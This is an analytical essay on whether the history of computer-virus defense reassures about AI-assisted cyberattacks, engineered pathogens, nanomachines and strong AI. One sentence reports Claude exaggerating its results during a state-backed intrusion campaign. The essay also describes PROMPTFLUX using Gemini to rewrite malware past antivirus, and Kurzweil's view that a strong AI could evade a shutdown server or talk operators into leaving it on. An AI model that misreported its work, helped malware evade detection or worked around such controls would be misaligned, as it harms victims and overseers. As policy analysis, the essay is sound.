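More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

This steady share is only partly reassuring, because if the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, they exploit twice as many flaws. But most of the newly recorded flaws already existed, and defenders can now repair them. The total is therefore a better measure of how hard people are searching than of how unsafe software has become, and neither the total nor the share measures damage.

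Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft has the resources to produce that many repairs, and it bundles them so customers don't have to install each one separately. But putting off updates has become riskier. The October updates fixed more than ten times as many flaws as an average month's updates in any earlier year, so customers who delayed them left many more known flaws open, although no customer uses every affected product.

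Many of the projects that received reports from Anthropic have not kept up. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is a repair rate of about 4 percent, far below the half that the defender needs in the calculation above.

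The true repair rate is probably higher, because some reports may have been recent and a maintainer can repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. An attacker also has to find the same flaws or steal the reports. Even so, thousands of unrepaired flaws become more dangerous as attackers get access to better models. Glasswing has shown that AI can find flaws faster than some maintainers can fix them, and in that situation more searching may help the attacker.

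### Intrusions and malware that use AI

Attackers were using AI well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites Google's finding that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea had used its Gemini model to research targets. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to work out how much money to demand.

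Anthropic described a more automated campaign that November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes produced passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

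The newsletter writer foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, discussed the risk of AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms in its 2025 edition. The 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

People directed these intrusions, and the AI did not copy itself from one victim to the next. Malware from 2025 shows some early steps in that direction. In August, attackers put malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The code used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. In November, Google described an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to evade antivirus software. It also tried to copy itself to USB sticks and shared drives. Google judged that it was still in testing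 and could not yet break into a victim's network.

A language model can rewrite malware to exploit the limits of detection that Cohen proved. But if the malware needs an AI company's model, the company can notice the requests and cut them off. Defenders limited the Conficker worm in much the same way. Malware that carried its own model would not have this weakness, but it would be harder to hide and could run on fewer machines, because a capable model is a very large file that needs a powerful computer.

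### Why slow patching hurts small organizations most

Murphy and Stone think the usual debate about offense and defense overlooks most companies. A firm like Google employs security specialists and can quickly adopt new defensive tools. The organizations Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge" have old software, few security staff and slow procedures for installing patches. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the previous year.

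Such neglect could make economic sense while skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose a break-in at a small firm would bring a criminal $20,000 but has only a 10 percent chance of success, for an expected income of $2,000. If the attack requires $5,000 worth of skilled labor, a rational criminal will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defenses have not changed.

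William Murray attributed the mildness of computer viruses to how few people want to do harm. AI also makes that less reassuring, because the few willing criminals did limited damage partly for lack of time.

AI also shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on people who haven't installed it. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take skill and time. Murphy and Stone report that one of them did this for several serious flaws within hours, using a 2024 Claude model, the flaws' published descriptions and the code's change history.

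Faster exploit development affects organizations that patch slowly far more than those that patch quickly. Suppose attackers once needed 25 days to build an exploit and now need one. An organization that installs patches after 30 days goes from five days of exposure to 29, while one that installs them after two days goes from none to one.

Small organizations can't always patch flaws sooner by working faster. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in widely used encryption software and had a simple fix. But that software was also inside industrial controllers and other products, whose owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to prepare an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

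Large companies can be slow too. In March 2017 the government warned the credit bureau Equifax about a serious software flaw. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans, and the company did not notice them until the end of July. Most of the people affected had no say in how Equifax ran its computers. Like the makers of insecure cameras, such a company bears only part of the harm.

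Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more only after an attack. Waiting worked well enough when attacks were scattered. If thousands of firms need help at once, there may not be enough specialists to hire, and replacing old systems takes years in any case.

### The long-run case for defenders

Murphy and Stone nonetheless expect a significant shift toward defense in the long run. A defender chooses which code to run and can examine it before an attacker sees it. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and the flaw was fixed before the next release. If companies checked all new code this way, attackers with equally good models would have much less to find.

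AI can also help with the other weaknesses. It can keep an up-to-date list of every machine and program a company uses, which might have revealed the application Equifax forgot. It can also watch network traffic for signs of intruders. They have to copy or change something to do damage, and doing so may reveal them. Organizations that are slow to adopt new technology would get some of these benefits without any effort, because they buy much of their software from companies that use the new tools.

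Garfinkel and Dafoe thought AI would decisively favor defenders if it let them find a large majority of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appeared. The rate of new flaws depends on both the quality and the amount of code people write. If AI halves the number of flaws per line but companies write three times as many lines, new flaws increase by 50 percent. Murphy and Stone took no position on which effect would be larger.

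The optimists' case also requires enough people to check and apply repairs. In 2025 Murphy and Stone did not consider producing fixes a bottleneck, because software makers had fixed 96.9 percent of the flaws reported by one Google team within its deadline, including extensions. The Glasswing backlog casts doubt on this for 2026, at least for projects with few maintainers. AI can write the repairs too, but someone still has to check that they don't break anything, as a faulty update did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

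None of this is a reason to expect that AI will make malware do more harm than computing does good. The best evidence from 2026 is about flaws and patches, while premise 1 is about damage, for which no comparable figures exist yet. But premise 1 describes the past, when it held partly because attackers lacked time. AI is removing that limit before most organizations have defenses that could replace it.

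### Restricted release as a form of restraint

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a lead during this dangerous period through restricted release, which means giving a powerful tool first, or only, to selected users such as defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this "differential access".

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why a head start could be valuable. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides start with an effort of 2, so that the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. If both sides raise their effort to 8 together, the attacker's expectation peaks at 2.5 along the way. If the defender reaches 8 first, the attacker's expectation drops to 0.4 and then climbs only to 1.6 as the attacker catches up, so the defender avoids the peak. This works only if the defender uses the time to repair the flaws. If it fixes only half of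 the flaws it finds, the attacker ends up with 4.8 usable flaws after catching up, whoever started first.

Anthropic's head start was short. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Waiting much longer might have achieved little, because competitors were close behind and Anthropic couldn't stop them from releasing similar models. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview had been about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, which was already available.

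Giving large technology firms access first protects many people outside the program, because almost everyone uses their software. But a volunteer who maintains an important library may need more help than Microsoft, and a town hospital has to install the repairs that others make. A better search tool alone solves neither problem. Money for maintainers and faster installation of repairs might help more.

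In Glasswing, Anthropic temporarily gave up offering a product, which is a narrow form of relinquishment. Kurzweil probably would not have objected, because the purpose was to strengthen defense. But the decision is hard to reconcile with his argument that defense worked because knowledge and tools were open to everyone, since Anthropic judged that defenders would do better if attackers did not have the same tools for a while. A leading company now treats some restraint as part of a good defense in software, the field Kurzweil's precedent came from.

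### The pause in cryptography research

The question of whether restraint should extend to research became public in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. Cryptography keeps data secret and proves that messages and software updates are genuine. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

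The National Security Agency, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already asked the companies to stop some of this work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their research at its request, Anthropic since October, according to the Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. VandeHei also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

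The agency was also considering rules that looked permanent. Sensitive cryptography work at AI companies would require a government security clearance, and the agency would see any significant discovery first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide such matters because code-breaking is a huge issue for national security.

There is a good argument for more caution with methods of breaking encryption than with ordinary software flaws. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it can send the patch to most users within days. A weakness in a widely used encryption method affects every product that relies on it, and replacing the encryption everywhere takes years. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages today and read them after learning how to break the encryption. Developing a way to break it also creates the risk that someone will steal that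 work. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing down. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports allowing time to prepare a remedy before the details of a flaw are published, but she opposes delaying the discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so stopping friendly experts from trying leaves everyone less certain which methods are safe. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves.

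Which side gains depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries, as in Rescorla's argument about software flaws. Two American companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others could too, although the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected foreign companies to do the forbidden research freely: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

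Giving the NSA a first look would also create risks. The agency had already lost control of the tool that attackers used in WannaCry and NotPetya. Because its work includes breaking codes, it may have a reason to leave a newly discovered weakness in place. The clearance requirement would exclude many foreign experts, and one source told Reuters that some might lose access to their own work.

The early results favor Goldwasser's distinction. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the public that the weaknesses exist but have not published their methods. On 2 December, the NSA and technology companies made an announcement that also did not explain how to carry out an attack, and it led Google and the software community Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Defenders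 knew to hurry only because someone had looked for the problem.

A short pause while the most important systems switch to the new methods could still be worthwhile, particularly if a company cannot protect its findings from theft. The pause would become less useful as more systems switched. A permanent clearance rule would be much harder to justify, because it would keep hindering friendly researchers after the urgent work was done, while foreign laboratories continued to search for weaknesses in those methods.

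## Applying the precedent to nanotechnology and biology

Premise 5 is that engineered organisms, nanomachines and AI resemble computer viruses in the respects that made defense work. But engineers can replace a broken encryption method, even if it takes years, while nobody can issue a new version of the human lung. The table lists six conditions that helped people defend software and shows how far each holds for nanomachines and for pathogens (germs that cause disease).

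| Condition in software | Nanomachines | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a fix costs almost nothing | Only if the defending machines copy themselves | No, because people must make, ship and give every dose |
| Owners can wipe and restore a machine | No, once something alive is gone | No |
| Makers can redesign the host | No, if the host is the living world | Hardly at all for people, but partly for buildings and water supplies |
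| Defenders share samples within hours | Unknown | Often for genetic sequences, rarely for the germs themselves |
| Defenders can test a fix safely | Only in simulations so far | Partly, but not by exposing people to lethal germs |
| Losses are survivable | Not in the worst case | Usually, but perhaps not in the worst case |

Kurzweil paid little attention to redesigning the host, although this approach has one of the best records against disease in biology. Large Windows worms became rare after 2004 mostly because Microsoft had changed the computers beforehand. Similarly, many cities ended cholera and typhoid epidemics by filtering and chlorinating their water, which also protects people from germs that nobody has identified. Cleaner air in schools and offices might do the same for some airborne diseases. But water systems are harder to change than Windows, because a city has to dig up its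 streets, whereas Microsoft could send its change to millions of machines over the Internet.

### Kurzweil's defensive nanobots

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote about nanobots, robots so small that useful work would take trillions of them. He thought they would have to copy themselves to reach that number. Living things would be ideal raw material for a nanobot that multiplied out of control, because it too would be made largely of carbon. He proposed keeping a permanent force of defensive nanobots in the environment. Some would watch for rogue replicators, and when they found one, others would quickly multiply and destroy it, much as the body's immune cells do.

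Kurzweil also estimated how fast an attack could go. He assumed that all living things together contain 10^45 carbon atoms and that a nanobot contains a million, so one nanobot would have to double about 130 times, to about 10^39 nanobots, to use up all the carbon. At 100 seconds per doubling, the fastest rate that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas thought possible, this would take about three and a half hours. The true amount of living carbon is much lower, roughly 550 billion tonnes, or 3 × 10^40 atoms, but correcting the figure removes only 15 doublings, or 25 minutes.

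Nanobots starting from one place would spread slowly because they are too small to travel quickly. Kurzweil (2006) expected the destruction to take weeks to circle the globe, which would give people time to see it and respond. He worried more about an attack in two stages. First, the nanobots would spread through the whole living world while using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, so that nobody noticed them. Then, at some trigger, they would all start multiplying where they were. Growing a thousand trillion times takes about 50 doublings, which he estimated would take about 90 minutes.

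Almost all of the damage would come in the last ten doublings, which would take about 17 minutes. Before then, the nanobots would have consumed only a thousandth of the living world. Nobody could design a defense in 17 minutes, so Kurzweil concluded that one must be in place beforehand.

This arithmetic leaves out the limit set by heat, which Freitas (2000) considered in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them produces heat, and he assumed that it takes about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram. He estimated that nanobots working slowly enough to warm the world by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would produce more heat, so the authorities could detect them sooner.

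Freitas's figure makes the 90 minutes hard to believe. Half of the material would be consumed in the last 100 seconds, when each kilogram of living matter would give off about 50 megajoules, enough heat to boil away 19 kilograms of water. The nanobots would therefore probably destroy themselves before they finished, though more efficient machines might avoid this. Heat would not help find the nanobots during the hidden stage, because there would be too few of them to warm anything.

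### Whether the defenders must replicate

Freitas wanted a defense that could not run out of control, so he proposed a surveillance system and factories, placed in advance, that would build defenders that could not copy themselves. Kurzweil discussed the plan with him and agreed that it would probably work at first. But he thought that as hostile nanobots became more intelligent, only defenders able to multiply on the spot could keep up with them.

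Suppose the factories can produce enough defenders to destroy a trillion attackers, and the attackers number a million when they are found and double every 100 seconds. They pass a trillion after 33 minutes. Having a thousand times the factory capacity, or finding the attackers when there were a thousand times fewer, would gain only another 17 minutes. Improving surveillance a thousandfold would probably be cheaper than expanding the factories that much, so Freitas's plan depends heavily on surveillance, which might miss an attack designed to stay hidden.

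Replicating defenders would themselves be dangerous, as the Welchia worm was on computer networks. Kurzweil acknowledged that spreading such a defense through the living world would look just like the first stage of the hidden attack. In an invented conversation in his 2005 book, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker changed the defenders' software so that they never stopped replicating, and Kurzweil's character replies that people will have to be careful about that.

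The software record applies directly to a planetary defense, because the defense would run on software. Attackers have already spread NotPetya through an update system and Shai-Hulud through code registries. A planetary defense would presumably need updates too, and anyone who took over its update system would control replicators that were already everywhere.

Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Joy called a nanotechnological shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone would try to deploy it. Kurzweil answered that people are better off with immune systems even though some get autoimmune diseases. That is true, but an autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, and evolution has had countless bodies in which to remove the worst immune systems. A shield for the whole planet would have to work the first time, because staff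 could not repair a forest eaten by defensive nanomachines the way they repaired computers one by one after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

### A ban on free-living replicators

Freitas and Merkle opposed giving up nanotechnology for much the same reasons as Kurzweil. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argues that German missiles fell on London instead of the reverse because a British law of 1875 barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. But the German missiles came from a military program, and the law did not stop the British government from funding a military program of its own.

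However, Freitas and Merkle also wanted a narrower ban. In 2000 Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage for their own materials and reproduce. Simulations and work on safer kinds of nanotechnology could continue. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) compared this with how governments treat explosives. Anyone may buy a highway flare, professionals need a license for larger fireworks, and only a few countries may have nuclear weapons.

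Manufacturers would lose little from the ban, because factories would not need free-living replicators. To survive outdoors, a replicator would have to move around, protect itself, carry its own instructions, digest whatever it found, and build copies from it. The small machines inside a nanotechnological factory would need only the ability to build, and they would stop working outside it. Software developers made a similar choice when they sent out programs from central servers instead of using worms.

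Freitas and Merkle also reproduce a passage in which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argues that the large number of computer viruses shows some people cannot resist making and releasing something that copies itself. The center concludes that society probably could not tolerate a community of amateurs releasing modified nanobots. Kurzweil used the history of computer viruses to support building a defense. He accepted the ban on replicators in the natural environment, but wanted exceptions for defensive nanobots and for probes to explore other solar systems.

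Nobody has built a nanobot that can reproduce outdoors, and the chemist Richard Smalley doubted that the necessary machinery was even possible. Defenses against such nanobots do not exist either, so none has been tested, and the record of computer viruses is a weak guide to how well they would work.

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that nanobot-based antiviral technologies would be fully effective in the 2020s and would end the danger from engineered viruses. People can already modify viruses, but as of late 2026 doctors have no such nanobots to defend against them.

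### Joy's objection that defense must be perfect

In 2000, Joy used the immune-system comparison to argue against defense. He told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that no single action can protect people from all biological viruses, so defenders have to stop every one. That would take a perfect immune system, able to deal with unknown viruses as well as known ones, which he thought was impossible.

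He was right that a perfect defense is impossible, as Cohen had proved for computer viruses. But a disease, like a computer virus, can die out without a perfect defense if it falls below the epidemic threshold. The World Health Organization eradicated smallpox with a vaccine that many people never received. Health workers in the last affected countries looked for cases and vaccinated everyone around each one. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a cook in Somalia, fell ill in 1977.

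The response to SARS in 2003, which Kurzweil cited, also supports his argument. Researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days of the outbreak and soon had a test for it, but there was no vaccine. Health officials ended the epidemic largely by finding and isolating patients, after fewer than 800 known deaths. This was easier because people with SARS were most infectious when they were already very ill. People with COVID-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms, and the same methods did not contain it in most countries.

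Joy's point is stronger if he meant that defenders must prevent every release. Someone must be infected before anyone knows about a germ, and even an outbreak that ends quickly can kill thousands. If many people try to release one, a small gap in the defense is enough for one of them to succeed. Vaccines are also narrower than many software defenses. A patch can stop attacks that nobody has written yet, while a vaccine usually works against one germ and its close relatives.

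In an interview with Huang (2006), *How much do we need to know?*, Joy also wondered whether a perfect immune system would even be desirable, because a species that nothing can harm stops evolving. If society had to remain vulnerable, attackers would always keep an advantage. This argument is not convincing, because human evolution takes many generations and nobody would leave children unprotected against measles to improve the genes of their distant descendants.

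Joy was also investing in defense by then. His venture capital firm had raised $200 million for work on pandemics, including antivirals, rapid tests and vaccines that were quick to manufacture. He still wanted limits on access to dangerous information, and thought they could greatly reduce the risk without much harm to innovation.

### How quickly a vaccine can follow a germ

Kurzweil thought the main difference between the two fields was drug regulation, which slows defenders but not terrorists. He complained that approval by the American Food and Drug Administration held up new health technologies by five to ten years. He also pointed out that scientists could not ethically test a defense by infecting people with a lethal germ. In his 2011 proposal, as described in *Ray Kurzweil*, biological defenders would still work as fast as antivirus firms.

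The COVID-19 vaccines tested how close they could come. The table follows the vaccine that the American company Moderna developed with government scientists, except for the last row, which covers all COVID-19 vaccines.

| Event | Date | Days after the design |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | −2 |
| Moderna and its partners settle the design | 13 January 2020 | 0 |
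| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March 2020 | 63 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July 2020 | 196 |
| Moderna applies for authorization | 30 November 2020 | 322 |
| FDA authorizes the vaccine | 18 December 2020 | 340 |
| About half of the world's people have completed a first course | End of 2021 | about 720 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, which is close to what Kurzweil wanted. Symantec's analysts had needed six hours for the Melissa virus, so the biologists were slower, but not by much given how much harder their problem was. The biologists had worked for years on related viruses and this type of vaccine, and could reuse most of what they knew.

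The formal review was a small part of the delay. Regulators spent 18 days reviewing Moderna's application, while trials in people took 259 days. A company would need most of that time even without regulation to learn whether its vaccine worked, though Kurzweil could count the trials as regulation because the FDA requires them. An antivirus firm can test a new signature against a large collection of ordinary programs overnight, while vaccine researchers have to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease.

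Regulators can shorten the process by accepting animal tests in place of human trials, as Kurzweil wanted them to do for defenses against bioterrorism. The FDA approved the drug tecovirimat for smallpox this way in 2018, because there were no smallpox patients left to treat. In later trials on people with mpox, a related disease, the drug did not make sores heal faster. It might still work against smallpox, but the result shows why skipping human trials is risky. A government that relied on such a drug might not learn that it was useless until an attack had begun.

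The argument for faster approval is stronger when a company only updates a vaccine already in use. In June 2022 the FDA advised manufacturers to add newer variants to their COVID-19 boosters. It authorized the updated shots two months later without waiting for a new large trial. This is closer to how antivirus firms work, since they change what their product recognizes and leave the rest alone. A future vaccine might reach people sooner if it were only a small change to a product with a long safety record.

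Even so, 340 days was very slow compared with the spread of the disease. Early in the pandemic, cases doubled about every three days in places that took no precautions, so there was time for more than 110 doublings before the FDA authorized the vaccine. It takes only 33 doublings to get from one person to everyone on Earth. By this measure, the administrators who blocked Slammer within an hour were slower still, because an hour was long enough for the worm to double more than 400 times.

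The two delays had very different consequences. Restarting a computer removed Slammer from its memory, and installing the patch then prevented reinfection. By the time the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine, more than 1.6 million people had died of confirmed COVID-19, and the true toll was certainly higher. Lockdowns and other precautions had slowed the spread of the disease, but they caused great hardship, and few societies could maintain them for years.

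Biology differed most from Kurzweil's model in delivery. CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers in 78 minutes, but vaccine makers had to fill and ship billions of doses, and at the end of 2021 only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received any. Some people who could get the vaccine refused it, just as some computer owners do not install patches. Even so, estimates of the deaths the vaccines prevented in their first year range from 14 to 20 million. Defenders can therefore do a great deal against a new germ, but even a vaccine designed in two days can arrive too late for millions of people.

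### Rees and Baker on who would use the technology

The astronomer Martin Rees took a different lesson from computer viruses, one about the people who write them. Rees (2006) warned in *Dark Material* that a single person would be able to cause massive disruption with a biological or computer attack. It would take only "a weirdo with the mindset of those who now design computer viruses", a mindset he compared to an arsonist's. Such people exist everywhere, he argued, and some of them are good at science. In the later paper *Existential Risks*, he predicted that millions would soon be able to misuse biotechnology, as they could already misuse computers.

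Kurzweil would reply, with premise 4, that most virus authors would stop if they thought their programs could kill. Rees partly agreed. He thought extremist groups with clear political aims were unlikely to release a germ, because they could not predict whom it would harm. But he did not expect this to stop a fanatic who believed there were too many people on the planet, since such a person's purpose would be to cause deaths.

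The anthrax attacks of 2001 are some evidence for Rees's view of scientists. Someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory. If the FBI was right, a larger defensive effort carries a risk that Kurzweil's argument leaves out, because it gives more people access to dangerous germs. Antivirus firms also employ people who could write viruses, but so many others can do it that these employees add little to the risk.

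Rees had worries like Joy's and read the virus record as a warning, but like Kurzweil he doubted that giving up the technology was the remedy. He called it naive to try to avoid disaster by holding back science, since people would lose the benefits as well. Biologists had paused gene splicing in the 1970s, but he thought a pause would be harder now that there are more biologists, in more countries, under more commercial pressure. If one country imposed strict rules, its best researchers might leave for another. He also feared that no ban could be fully enforced.

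Rees bet $400 against the psychologist Steven Pinker on this danger. According to UnHerd, Rees would win if bioterror or a biotechnology accident caused a million casualties within six months, in an event starting by the end of 2020. The deadline passed without a settlement, largely because scientists still disagreed about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. This is another difference from computer viruses, which always have human authors. If nobody can tell whether an attack or accident took place, it is hard to judge how well either biological defense or restraint has worked.

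Stewart Baker, who created the policy office of the US Department of Homeland Security, made the most direct argument against optimism from the computer precedent. *Moore's Outlaws* (Baker, 2015) describes a pattern in which a new technology brings benefits first and serious misuse later. His example is computer crime, which grew out of viruses that people wrote to show off. When Microsoft made Windows more secure after 2002, attackers moved on to other programs and to deceiving users.

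If Baker's pattern is general, a technology's early safety record is weak evidence that it will stay safe. Kurzweil cited the thirty years without reported accidents after biologists agreed on their rules for gene splicing. Baker could answer that for most of that period the tools were still expensive and hard to use, as computers were before the 1980s. In *Skating on Stilts* (Hoover Institution, 2010), he wrote that custom-made DNA had fallen from $10 per unit in 2000 to about 25 cents in 2009. He expected that anyone who could get a computer virus would soon be able to get a made-to-order biological one, and that within ten years any competent biologist with a good laboratory would be able to recreate smallpox.

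The technical part of this forecast was roughly right. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had recreated horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered. But the attacks that Baker feared have not happened. Making a working germ takes more skill than making a computer virus. Freitas and Merkle describe a program that let a visiting journalist produce a destructive piece of malware by clicking a few boxes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it harmed no one when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. Baker's comparison is therefore more persuasive about the direction of change than about its speed.

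Baker's own evidence points to a practical kind of restraint. When journalists asked a dozen DNA manufacturers whether they checked orders for sequences that terrorists could use, only five said yes. One reporter had a slightly altered fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to his home. Since 2009 a group of large manufacturers has voluntarily screened both orders and customers. Like the iPhone's rules about which programs may run, screening leaves most users free to do what they want, but it fails if a customer can go to a manufacturer that does not check.

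### Why disclosure works differently in biology

A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can report it to Microsoft, which can fix it and send customers the fix. No manufacturer can do this for the human body. Someone who learns how to make a germ more dangerous can tell health agencies and vaccine companies in confidence, but they may need years to prepare a defense, and might not find one. Until they have one, publishing the discovery mostly helps attackers. In Peter Swire's terms, such a discovery is often closer to a military secret than to open-source software.

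*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) argues that existing security measures in biology are poorly suited to dangerous information. Its cases include a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and the dispute over experiments that made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. In 2011 an American advisory board asked the bird flu researchers to leave out some details. The board changed its mind the next year after they revised their papers, and journals published them.

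Both disputes broke out after the work was complete. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend that scientists consider how dangerous the results could be before they start. Scientists should then ask how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions, and release it in the way that most favors those with good intentions. This can mean publishing everything or telling only the people who can prepare a defense. Software researchers do something similar when they give a company 90 days to repair a flaw. No one can set a sensible deadline for a vaccine, however, because it may never be developed.

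Joy and Kurzweil reached a similar position in October 2005, after American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and published its genome in an open database. Kurzweil objected first. He called the publication "extremely dangerous" and wanted the data removed immediately, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005). Eight days later, he and Joy published an op-ed in the New York Times.

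In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) judged that publishing the virus's genome was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb. Recreating a virus doesn't require rare materials such as plutonium, and a contagious virus might kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill a million. They suggested that scientists could publish particular insights, such as one about a mutation that made the virus so deadly, and share the full genome only with researchers who gave security assurances. They also called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a defensive program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

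The scientists had serious reasons for publishing the genome. Other researchers could use it to look for warning signs in new flu viruses, and an American advisory board had reviewed the work and supported its release. In 2010 a team reported that the vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice from the 1918 virus. This reduced the danger from the published genome, although the team might also have obtained the data if access had been restricted. Nobody is known to have misused the genome in the 21 years since its publication. That is reassuring, but 21 years is a short time when the danger will last as long as the data does.

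The op-ed fits badly with premise 3, and with Kurzweil's claim in his book of the same year that restricting knowledge would have slowed the response to computer viruses. He could reply that he had praised openness only among "responsible practitioners", and that the op-ed would have let them see the genome. But letting only approved people see the data is still a form of restricted release. Someone would also have to decide who counts as responsible. Virus defenders mostly did this through informal trust among people who knew one another.

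A better defense of his position is that the right policy depends on whether the germ is already spreading. When researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, thousands of laboratories could start work on tests and vaccines, and secrecy would have protected nobody because the virus was already infecting people. The 1918 virus, by contrast, no longer existed outside a few laboratories. Publishing its genome gave defenders some insight but also gave others a way to bring the virus back. The same distinction applies to software, where publishing a flaw is easier to justify once attackers are using it.

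That distinction makes Kurzweil's two positions compatible, but it also makes premise 3 much weaker outside software. Openness helps when defenders can act on what they learn before attackers do. In biology, they often can when a germ is already in circulation, but much less often when someone would first have to make it, and Joy wrote about the second kind in 2000.

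## Applying the precedent to AI systems

An intelligent machine might study the defenses against it and plan around them, which germs and nanomachines cannot do. In 2000, Joy was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that the defenses he proposed for the first two would not be enough against machines more intelligent than people.

### Kurzweil's exception for strong AI

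One of Kurzweil's safeguards for nanotechnology was the "broadcast architecture", an idea he took from Ralph Merkle. Under this design, a nanomachine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure server each time, so its makers can stop the copying by shutting down the server. Kurzweil thought that this would probably prevent accidents but that an intelligent machine would easily get around it. It might work out the instructions for itself or talk an operator into leaving the server on.

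He concluded that no "purely technical strategy" would work against strong AI, his term for AI at or above the human level, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. "Always" is probably too strong. No eavesdropper, however intelligent, can read a message encrypted with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. But most real defenses rely on software with undiscovered flaws and on people who can make mistakes, so the claim is plausible for them.

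Kurzweil hoped instead that AI would come to share human values. He wanted society to foster those values now and leave development to an open market, where customers would accept or reject each small step. He admitted that his approach sounded vague and was not foolproof. It also has little to do with how people contained computer viruses.

The exception for strong AI also weakens Kurzweil's case for nanotechnology, because he expected strong AI to help defenses stay ahead of hostile nanomachines. In an invented conversation in his book, a character named Ned Ludd points out that this assumes the AI is on people's side, and Kurzweil's character agrees. If the precedent gives no assurance about strong AI, it can't give much assurance about a defense that depends on strong AI.

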